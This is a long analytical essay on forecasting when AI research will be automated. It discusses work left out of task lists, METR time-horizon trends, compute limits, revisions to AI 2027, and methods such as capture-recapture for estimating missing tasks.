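Anthropic's account also includes an example of work that people would probably leave off a plan. In April 2026 its AI, Claude, made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of software error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If the fixes had been essential, forgetting them would have caused a delay of years without AI and a few weeks at most with it. But Anthropic presents them as work nobody would otherwise have done, so leaving them out of a forecast might not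 have made it any less accurate.

### Work that AI can't easily check

The tasks most likely to cause a long delay are those where AI can't tell whether it has done well. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated AI's time horizon at a 50% success rate as of March 2026. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, it was somewhere between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's tests. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it was a third to a half as long as on METR's tests. The time horizon was therefore something like 40 to 60 times as long on the easy-to-check tasks as on ordinary tasks at AI companies.

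AI does well on the convenient tasks because it can write its own tests, run them and keep fixing whatever fails. A bad decision along the way rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt gave AI agents two software projects that would each take people three to 30 years, and they completed what looked like three to 12 months of that work. On a hard AI research task, improving something people had already optimised well, the agents made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

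Building internal tools and writing faster versions of a precisely specified experiment are often easy to check, but most AI research needs either expensive experiments or good judgment. Greenblatt expected AI that excelled only at easily checked software to speed up research moderately before something else limited progress. Even so, the results helped raise Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and fast engineers with mediocre judgment could do a lot of it.

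Models have improved since March, and their judgment may be improving too. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so these percentages aren't a fair comparison of people and AI. But the increase suggests that models are getting better at one of the things that held them back in Greenblatt's tests.

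Automation can also create work. If reading colleagues' code used to take 5% of engineers' time, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take 40%. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude. The company has started using AI reviewers, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Review would look like a minor task in a list of what researchers did in 2024, so a forecaster who relied on that list could miss a delay that hardly existed before AI wrote the code.

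### Limits on computing power

Greenblatt thought Newman had neglected a more serious constraint, the number of chips. If a company made a billion copies of each of the world's 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them 1,000 times faster, Greenblatt would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster, because mathematicians can mostly work without experiments. But AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster still have to wait for their experiments to run.

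Kwa cites a rough rule from Greenblatt that the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If researchers produce 2.83 times as much with the same chips, research as a whole goes 1.77 times faster, which is in line with METR's later estimate for Anthropic. At that speed, a forgotten task that needs four years of human work would still take 27 months.

Researchers don't know how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this in two ways from limited data. In their main model, labour substitutes well for computing power, so automated researchers could keep speeding up progress without many more chips. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments at leading companies, they found that labour could barely substitute for computing power, which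 would mean that better automated researchers achieve little unless the supply of chips also grows.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had even less evidence for AI 2027. They asked six AI safety researchers how fast the researchers would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, since research at the leading companies uses more computing power. They used that guess to estimate that staff who worked 30 times faster would speed up progress only sevenfold. With the original 60%, the estimate would have been about fourteenfold.

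When chips are the constraint, forgotten experiments delay research more than forgotten labour does. If researchers are already waiting for chips, an extra week of analysis may cause no delay. But an extra experiment that occupies every chip for three months delays everything else by three months, however fast the AI works, unless the company gets more chips or finds a smaller experiment that answers the same question. Forecasters who have already lowered their multiplier because chips are scarce count the same delay twice if they also treat waiting for ordinary experiments as work that AI can't speed up.

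## Trends and track records as a check on lists of steps

The main argument for the outside view is that the time a past project took includes work nobody listed in advance. If engineers lost six months to a problem they hadn't foreseen, those six months are part of the project's recorded duration. Leaving work off a list of steps tends to make a forecast too early. A forecaster who uses the records of past projects doesn't need to know what the unlisted work was, as long as the new project runs into about as much unexpected trouble as the old ones did.

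### Choosing the past cases

Kahneman and Tversky recommended the outside view in the 1979 paper that named the planning fallacy. Kahneman learned its value himself in the 1970s, while helping to write a school curriculum on decision-making in Israel. The team members each wrote down how long they still needed, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. Fox's own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's because he hadn't thought to use the record he knew.

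The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned this advice into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. A planner picks a group of similar finished projects, finds out how far each one overran its estimate, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. In his 2004 guidance for Britain's transport department, Flyvbjerg advises railway planners to add 40% to their cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. For roads the figures are 15% and 32%. The guidance counts trams as railways, though a tram line on city streets also has something in common with a road.

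Choosing a reference class is much harder for automated AI research. Using early predictions of human-level AI would move a forecast later, since several of their dates passed without it. Using forecasts of AI progress since about 2020 would move it earlier. Large computing projects are another candidate. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 of them in 2011 and found an average cost overrun of only 27%, but one project in six cost about three times its budget and ran almost 70% over schedule. Using that class would mostly extend the late end of a forecast's range. A forecaster can defend any of these choices, and will probably be most convinced by the one that agrees with their existing view.

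A trend in AI's own performance leaves forecasters less room to choose which past cases to use, because the cases all belong to one series. AI Futures Project's best guess is that extending trends has worked better than intuition alone. One of its examples is an old method of predicting AGI, which assumes that AGI will arrive when computers match the brain's processing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used it to predict AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both used it to predict AGI in the late 2020s. AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record, but Moravec's first date was wrong by at least 16 years, and it is too early to judge the others.

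### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR calculates time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. If a time horizon doubles every *D* months, the wait until it reaches a required length is

*D* × log₂(required time horizon ÷ current time horizon).

In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They thought it about equally likely that the doubling time would stay constant or that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The table applies both assumptions to different views of the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. It counts a year as 2,000 working hours and leaves out AI's help with research and the extra time needed to make the AI cheap and fast.

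| Required time horizon | Doublings | Date at a steady pace | Date if doublings speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (low end of Lifland's 80% range) | 9.3 | September 2028 | July 2027 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 9.9 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 100 years (Newman's figure) | 19.6 | July 2032 | June 2028 |
| 1,200 years (high end of Lifland's 80% range) | 23.2 | November 2033 | August 2028 |

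The first column includes an allowance for the unlisted work. Lifland thought an AI could probably automate large coding projects if it reliably finished work that takes the best people six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks leave out some of the difficulties of real work. He guessed that the most important of these was poor feedback. The people METR timed also knew less about the code than a company's staff would, and on problems from METR's own software they took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff. Going from six months to ten years is a factor of 20, or a little over four doublings. At a steady pace, Lifland was therefore adding about 19 months for all the differences between METR's tests and a real job.

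Jurkovic's figure is far lower partly because the people METR timed often failed at the longer tasks, and by the same measure their own time horizon would have been only about 90 minutes. An AI could therefore outperform them on many coding tasks long before its time horizon reached ten years.

The top of Lifland's range for the required time horizon is about 15,000 times the bottom, but at a steady pace the dates for the two ends are only about five years apart, because each doubling of the requirement adds 4.5 months. Newman's requirement of 100 person-years gives a date about 15 months later than Lifland's median. If doublings speed up, the dates for the two ends of the range are only 13 months apart. On that assumption, even an infinite time horizon would be reached in 45 months, so a forecaster could add any amount of forgotten work to the requirement without moving the date past December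 2028. The shape of the trend then matters far more than the allowance for missing work, and the evidence for a speed-up in 2025 was a handful of recent models.

Forecasters also revise the requirement when a new model impresses them. Kokotajlo cut his from three years to one after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At the four-month doubling time he was then using, this change alone would make the date predicted by a steady trend about six months earlier. He may have been right, but he was changing his mind about how much work the tests leave out, which the trend doesn't measure.

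Cotra (2026) argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a much shorter time horizon might be enough. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each action depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and people almost always divide projects that take years. If long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some agents assigning tasks to others. An 80-hour horizon is eight doublings below Lifland's ten years, so AI would reach it three years earlier if the doubling rate stays constant.

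Newman's experience at Scalyr suggests the opposite, since the company's most important decision depended on an understanding of the whole project that no one could have gained from a single task. Cotra similarly doubts that dividing projects will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for agents that never see the whole might itself take two months. But agents are cheap to run and patient, so they could keep far more detailed records than human teams do.

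### Obstacles that the trend doesn't contain

A trend reflects only the kinds of obstacle that arise in the tasks used to measure it. METR's latest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

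Designing a test is part of AI research, so this is direct evidence of a gap between the trend and the job. The count would be zero whether AI was nowhere near a useful design or just short of one, so the result doesn't show how long the gap will take to close.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about two minutes and 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in the trend came from crossing this easier range, so extrapolating the trend could give dates that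 are too early.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on METR's tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at a doubling time of four months that would shift a forecast date by only about five months. The doubling time itself could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more of METR's data.

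So far, though, simple extrapolation has underestimated progress more often than it has overestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Extending the older trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher number because growth seemed to be speeding up. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. METR had so few long tasks that the 95% range was 5 to 66 hours. But Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and by March Cotra expected the time horizon to exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

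### How the forecasters revised AI 2027

Some very detailed forecasts have also given dates that were too late. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which divided AI research into many tasks, originally gave 2040 as the date for AGI. With newer figures for computing power and software progress, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project. The division into tasks did not change, but the inputs grew faster than Davidson had expected.

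The AI Futures Project's own dates have gone in both directions.

| Update | Median forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2032 (Lifland) | A new model in which AI helps less with research before it automates coding |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in time horizons and more useful coding agents |
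| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods that extend AI's speedup of coding and AI companies' revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027 (all forecasters) | METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic |

The change, which seemed to support the critics in December 2025, came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full coding automation. The size of that speedup later surprised the group. Lifland and colleagues think METR's findings imply that AI is making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times faster. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

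Kokotajlo had been somewhat more confident in August because three ways of forecasting the Automated Coder, extrapolating trends in time horizons, coding speedups and revenue, gave almost the same date. At that time he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and three months later he expected one in 2027. But all three methods fed into the same model of how automation speeds up research, so they could share its mistakes.

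Most of the forecasts behind the November update contain no list of remaining work. Extending AI's recent progress in research taste in a straight line gives a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also kept only the simulations from their existing model that matched the 1.7 figure, and these had a median of February 2027. When they also required the simulations to show a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. Several of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group published quickly, warned of possible errors in the modelling, and had not reached a firm conclusion about why its model had been wrong.

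### Scoring the story against events

The group also checks *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. Kokotajlo's method is to write a detailed sequence of events, wait, see whether reality is broadly following it, and then adjust the remaining dates to match the pace so far. In April 2026, events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which suggested an Automated Coder in 2028. In August, Kokotajlo put the pace at 75%, which suggested mid-2027, while 60% would have suggested early 2028.

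Comparing a detailed scenario's predicted pace with actual progress so far, then adjusting the remaining timeline to match, provides an outside view. If the forecasters overlooked work in the period that has already passed, progress should be slower than they predicted, and stretching the remaining timeline allows for similar omissions later. This adjustment doesn't account for an obstacle that first appears near full automation. The measured pace also depends on the choice of measures and how they are averaged.

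A single measure of the pace of progress doesn't capture some of the story's errors. The group's largest numerical error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. As far as the forecasters could tell, by August 2026 the Chinese government had not combined the country's AI projects or prioritized getting chips. American companies' security was also weaker than in the story. Progress in coding was roughly on course, but readers who found the story more believable because of the Chinese government's role were persuaded by a detail that didn't help predict what happened.

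In August, AI's contribution to research was further behind the scenario's pace than most other measures were, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By November, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of the scenario. The change may reflect real acceleration, better data from inside Anthropic, or both. Either way, the August score is not settled evidence that the scenario was too fast.

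### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment is some of the best evidence on the progress multiplier, because its staff saw data about unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did work equivalent to two and a half full-time jobs at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

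The public estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR found that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggested this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

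Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the idea that some forgotten task will soon hold up progress. But much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and METR thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

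Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work roughly tenfold to double the pace of overall progress. Progress comes from both more training compute and better software, so if only software speeds up, it has to improve about two to three times as fast. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in software, or about four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher than this because AI has to help even more to keep up the pace as researchers use up the easier ideas.

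Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which seems to fit Cotra's estimate of ten. But Kwa's estimate, based on the company's code output in the spring, was under three. Cotra's and Kwa's estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because models improved over the summer and Cotra acknowledges that the true figure could be much higher or lower than ten. Still, the gap between them shows how little anyone can infer about the speed of research labour from the speed of progress.

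The result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

### A mathematics problem solved 24 years early

The 2023 survey of AI researchers included an item on solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to do this within 27 years, by 2050. On 20 November 2026, three years after the survey, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge found the proof with Claude. In a remark quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and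 Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The item was about when the task would be feasible for a well-resourced laboratory, so delays in adoption don't explain the error. A forecast can still be reasonable if its 50% date is 24 years too late, because the researchers gave some probability to every earlier year. It would take many such items to show that they were consistently too pessimistic. Choosing this item also makes AI progress look better against the forecasts, because it had the latest date of the survey's 39 narrower tasks and a computer can check a proof. A fair score would also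 include the tasks that need robots.

The error is also weak evidence about lists of work, because the researchers weren't adding up steps towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They probably underestimated how quickly AI would improve, which can make a forecast too late whether or not it leaves out any tasks.

### Developers who expected AI to save time

The best experimental evidence of optimism comes from METR's trial in early 2025. METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

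Using AI created work that is easy to leave out of an estimate. Developers wrote prompts, waited for answers, checked the code and repaired or discarded much of it, and they accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. Someone who listed only the tasks that existed before AI and reduced the time for writing code would have expected AI to save time.

When METR (2026) collected new data, it estimated speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times rather than the earlier slowdown, as Lifland and colleagues report. METR thought these estimates were too low, because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study that might forbid them from using it. This selection problem will get worse as AI improves, because the developers it helps most will have more reason to stay out of the study.

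The trial's more lasting lesson is that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the survey was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that accurate answers of this kind are hard to get. The same doubt applies to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff now report, and to any forecast that extends such reports into 2027. The November benchmark estimate is better evidence because it doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own speed, but it is evidence only of a company's overall progress on well-specified tasks.

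### When two errors cancel

Even if past forecasts predicted dates that were too late, their lists of work may still have been incomplete. Suppose a forecaster lists 36 months of human work and expects AI to make it 1.5 times faster, so the forecast is 24 months. The list leaves out another 12 months of work, a quarter of the total, but AI makes all 48 months of work 2.4 times faster. The project then takes 20 months and finishes four months earlier than forecast.

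| Forecaster's correction | Forecast | Error when the project takes 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 4 months too late |
| Adds the missing work | 32 months | 12 months too late |
| Raises the speedup to 2.4 | 15 months | 5 months too early |
| Makes both corrections | 20 months | None |

Anyone who saw only the dates would conclude that the forecaster had been too pessimistic and should stop worrying about work missing from the list. This could be why Lifland's warnings to himself about unknown unknowns now look like a mistake. He may have been right that the list was too short and still made the forecast worse by adding to it.

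The AI Futures Project's November update mostly makes the correction in the third row. If its forecasters had been both underestimating AI's help and leaving out work, they have now corrected only one of two errors that offset each other, and their next miss could be in the opposite direction. Their past revisions can't show whether this is so, because a revision is only a change of opinion and the superhuman AI researcher has not yet arrived. The four updates also aren't independent, since the same few people made them with related models during one unusual year.

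## Elicitation methods that allow for unlisted work

Forecasters can estimate how much work nobody has thought of yet, even though they can't name it. In one six-step method, forecasters estimate the whole project, list its parts independently, add an allowance for what the lists miss, look for ways round the obstacles, divide the work in other ways, and compare the answer with past cases. Most of the evidence for these steps comes from other fields, such as software inspection and hospital safety, and the full procedure is untested.

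### Estimate the whole before making a list

An organiser first asks each forecaster for the dates by which automated AI research has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The question should define the milestone but give no examples of the work, because examples can move the answer in either direction, as they did in the experiment on formatting a document. This question comes first because once forecasters have read a list of examples, the organiser can't find out what they would have said without it.

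Comparing this first answer with a later estimate built from lists shows how much listing changed the forecast. It doesn't show which answer is better, because in the experiments on chores and spending, listing improved the estimates of people who had been too optimistic but worsened those of people who hadn't.

Forecasters who have written down a date may adjust their later answers to match it. With enough forecasters, the organiser can avoid this by randomly assigning some to estimate the whole and others to make lists.

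Forecasters should also say what their estimates include. In *Understanding Reasons for Errors in Software Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Moløkken studied 68 projects at a Norwegian software company where people used "estimated effort" to mean slightly different things. For most projects it seemed to mean the most likely effort plus a buffer for surprises. An organiser who doesn't know whether an estimate contains a buffer can't tell how much to add to it.

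### Estimate missing tasks from the overlap between lists

Next, experts list the subtasks without talking to each other. Suppose one expert lists 20 tasks and another lists 25, with 10 in common. The first expert thought of 10 of the second expert's 25 tasks, or 40%. If the first expert also thought of 40% of all the tasks there are, the total is 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50. The two lists contain 35 different tasks, so 15 are on neither. In general, lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ tasks with *m* in common suggest a total of

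*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

Biologists call this capture-recapture. They tag the animals they catch on one day, release them, and count how many of a second day's catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) applies the same formula to the causes and effects that people name.

The formula depends on four assumptions, which *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out before estimating deaths in Gaza. The population must stay the same, all its members must be equally likely to appear on a list, the lists must be independent, and members must be matched across lists without error. Lists of AI research tasks could violate all four. For example, automation changes the set of tasks by creating new work, such as reviewing large amounts of AI-written code.

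The estimate is too low when some tasks are more likely to be listed than others. Suppose there are 60 tasks, and each of two experts thinks of 80% of the 30 obvious ones and 10% of the 30 obscure ones. Each list will have about 27 tasks, and about 19.5 will be on both. The formula gives 27 × 27 ÷ 19.5, or about 37 tasks. The two lists together contain about 34.5 different tasks, so the estimate implies that about three are missing, when the true number is about 25. The overlap also gives no information about tasks that neither expert could have thought of, so forecasters should normally treat the estimate as a lower bound.

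Two teams at English hospitals made this kind of omission. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) had each team list what could go wrong when staff gave patients two antibiotics, then compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, and only 13 of the 22 relevant incidents were of types the teams had identified. The sample is small and depends on what staff chose to report, but no calculation from the two lists could have revealed the omission.

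The estimate can also be too high. Experts who specialise in different parts of the work will list few of the same tasks, even if their combined list is complete. Failing to recognise that two entries describe the same task also raises the estimate. In the example with lists of 20 and 25, overlooking two of the ten matches would raise the estimated number of missing tasks from 15 to about 25.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes two groups with similar backgrounds that looked for risks at the same clinic, using the same diagram of its work but different methods. One group found 61 risks and the other 72, and less than half of each list appeared on the other. The two researchers who compared the lists at first agreed only moderately about which risks matched, and they had to add a category for partial matches. Lists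 of research tasks would be hard to match for the same reason if one included "prepare the data" and another included "remove duplicates from the data".

### How well the overlap method works

The best test used documents with a known number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from software professionals at NASA who had each searched descriptions of planned software for defects. Each document contained 15 to 29 defects and had six to eight inspectors. Briand and colleagues formed every possible smaller group of inspectors and estimated the number of defects from how much each group's members' findings overlapped.

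The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas worked well enough to use. Some typically gave totals more than 20% too low, and the less biased ones occasionally gave totals several times too high. With four or more inspectors, formulas that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others did better. Briand and colleagues recommend one called the jackknife. In its simplest form, it takes the number of different items across all *k* lists and adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that appear on only one list. If five experts name 40 different tasks, and 15 of those are on only one list, the estimate is 40 + 0.8 × 15, or 52.

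*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) also found that the method's estimates were too low, and that a correction based on experience improved them. Forecasters of automated AI research have no comparable experience on which to base a correction. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that even in software, researchers had mostly evaluated the method rather than reported on its use in practice.

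*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the hazards that two competing contractors listed for the same piece of equipment in a British defence project. Halfway through the design phase, the contractors had listed 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common, which suggests a total of about 84, including those neither had listed. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, which lowers the estimate to about 47.

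The estimate fell partly because the customer had abandoned some optional features. Without those features, the halfway estimate was about 68, still 21 more than the final one. The early overlap may have been too small because the contractors had different designs or described the same hazard differently. The later overlap may have been too large because both teams had settled on the same familiar hazards. Different auditors also matched the lists each time. The final estimate that the lists were nearly complete is therefore not very reassuring.

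One expert may list the tasks needed to extend current AI training methods, while another lists the tasks needed for a new method. A company would need to complete only one of these lists, so combining them would overstate the work. All the experts should therefore assume the same approach, and the organiser can repeat the exercise for a different one.

An organiser should ask at least four people with different experience, such as someone who trains models, someone who keeps the chips running and someone who manages researchers. This variety makes the combined list more complete, but it also reduces the overlap between their lists, which raises the estimate of what is missing.

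Checklists belong after this step. If everyone starts from Epoch AI's list of over 60 research tasks, their own lists will overlap because they read the same document. Afterwards, a checklist helps people find common omissions, and the software projects that used one had much more accurate estimates. Modern Analyst, a website for software analysts, recommends writing checklists for recurring work, advice that suits data cleaning better than an unprecedented research problem.

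Forecasters who estimate the number of missing tasks still need to estimate how long those tasks would take. If the 35 listed tasks take 70 months in total, 15 more of average length would add 30 months, provided they had to be done one after another. Experts may be more likely to forget small tasks, in which case 30 months is too high. They may also forget a large task because no company has had to do it yet.

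### Size the catch-all from past projects

The third step is to estimate how long the work missing from the lists will take. Records of finished projects are a better guide for this than intuition, because people relying on intuition tend to give a catch-all category too little weight, as in the experiment with the car that wouldn't start.

An organiser would take the original plans of several research projects and compare them with what the staff spent their time on. If a share *u* of the total time went to work that wasn't in the plan, and the listed tasks take *L* months, the catch-all should be

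*L* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*).

For example, if unlisted work takes 40% of a project's total time, 30 months of listed tasks need another 20 months, because 20 is 40% of the 50-month total. Adding 40% of the 30 listed months would allow only 12 months for unlisted work, which is too few.

Plans also include tasks that nobody ends up doing, just as people in the spending experiment listed things they never bought. Suppose a team plans 100 days of work, 20 of which prove unnecessary, and does 45 days of unlisted work. The project takes 125 days, so the right allowance is 25 days. An allowance of 45 days would be right only if the planner also removed the 20 unnecessary days.

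Few companies publish this kind of record, so forecasters usually have to use overruns instead. A review cited by Jørgensen and Moløkken found that software projects take 30–40% more effort than planned on average. They set aside another figure, 89%, because they thought its sample had too many bad estimates.

An overrun is an imperfect measure of forgotten work, because it can include extra time spent on known tasks and may omit forgotten work that a buffer absorbed. To separate these effects, *Why is software late?* (van Genuchten, 1991) classified the reasons for differences between plan and reality in 160 software activities, covering more than 15,000 hours of work. AI companies could do the same with their research projects.

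Where time records are available, they are preferable to people's explanations of why an estimate was wrong, because those explanations are biased. Jørgensen and Moløkken found that staff tended to blame bad estimates on things outside their control and to credit good ones to their own skill or experience. Someone who left half the work out of an estimate may therefore blame the overrun on a difficult client.

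The past projects should also be similar in size and novelty. *Factors affecting on-time delivery in agile software development* found that size, dependencies on other work, the team's familiarity and its past record of delivery helped to explain delays. Automating AI research would be larger and less familiar than the projects in any company's records, so there is a reason to choose a catch-all towards the high end of past experience. AI might also help with the unlisted work, but the forecaster should account for that help later, through the progress multiplier, and not in the human-only time.

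Forecasters who include even a generous catch-all still assume that the future will be somewhat like the past. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that classical risk assessment assumes experts can identify the possible failures in advance. This works for nuclear reactors and aircraft, but poorly for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. They discuss harm from AI rather than the time needed to build it, but forecasters of automated research face the same problem.

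### Look for ways round the obstacles

Listing the remaining work draws forecasters' attention to what could slow AI down. The fourth step is to spend as much time considering what could make each item quicker or unnecessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not do this in their forecast for 2043.

The organiser should link each workaround to the obstacle it avoids. Suppose solving a problem directly would take 12 months, but there is a 40% chance that a workaround would cut this to three. The expected time is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 3, or 8.4 months. If forecasters instead judge every workaround as a separate route to automated research, the probabilities they give will probably add up to too much. The calculation should also treat workarounds that depend on the same breakthrough as succeeding or failing together.

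In a premortem, a popular way of finding obstacles, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. Forecasters could imagine that AI research still isn't automated five years after their median date. In experiments by Newby-Clark and colleagues, people disregarded their own pessimistic scenarios. Those experiments did not use premortems, but they suggest that the exercise is more useful for adding to a list of obstacles than for directly changing a forecaster's date.

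Tetlock's experts had the opposite problem and took the futures they imagined too seriously. A premortem should therefore be paired with an exercise in which forecasters imagine that automation arrived well before their median date. The organiser can then turn the reasons from both exercises into estimates for particular steps, without asking how likely each story feels.

### Add averages, and allow for shared causes

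Forecasters often add the medians of several steps to get the median of the total. When the estimates are skewed, this works only if all the steps run early or late together.

Suppose there are seven gaps, each with a median of 6 months and an 80% interval of about 1.1 to 33 months. The medians add up to 42 months. But each gap can be only six months shorter than its median, while it can be years longer. If each follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, its average is

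median × exp(*σ*² ÷ 2), where *σ* = ln(33 ÷ 1.1) ÷ 2.56.

Here *σ* is about 1.33 and the average is about 14.5 months. The average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages, so the average total is about 101 months, more than twice the sum of the medians.

The median and range of the total depend on whether the gaps share causes. For example, a new training method that teaches AI to plan well could shorten most of the gaps at once. The correlation measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the logarithms of the gaps move together.

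| Correlation between gaps | Median total | 80% range | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | about 78 months | 39 to 185 | 101 |
| 0.7 | about 52 months | 12 to 230 | 101 |
| 1 (all move together) | 42 months | 8 to 231 | 101 |

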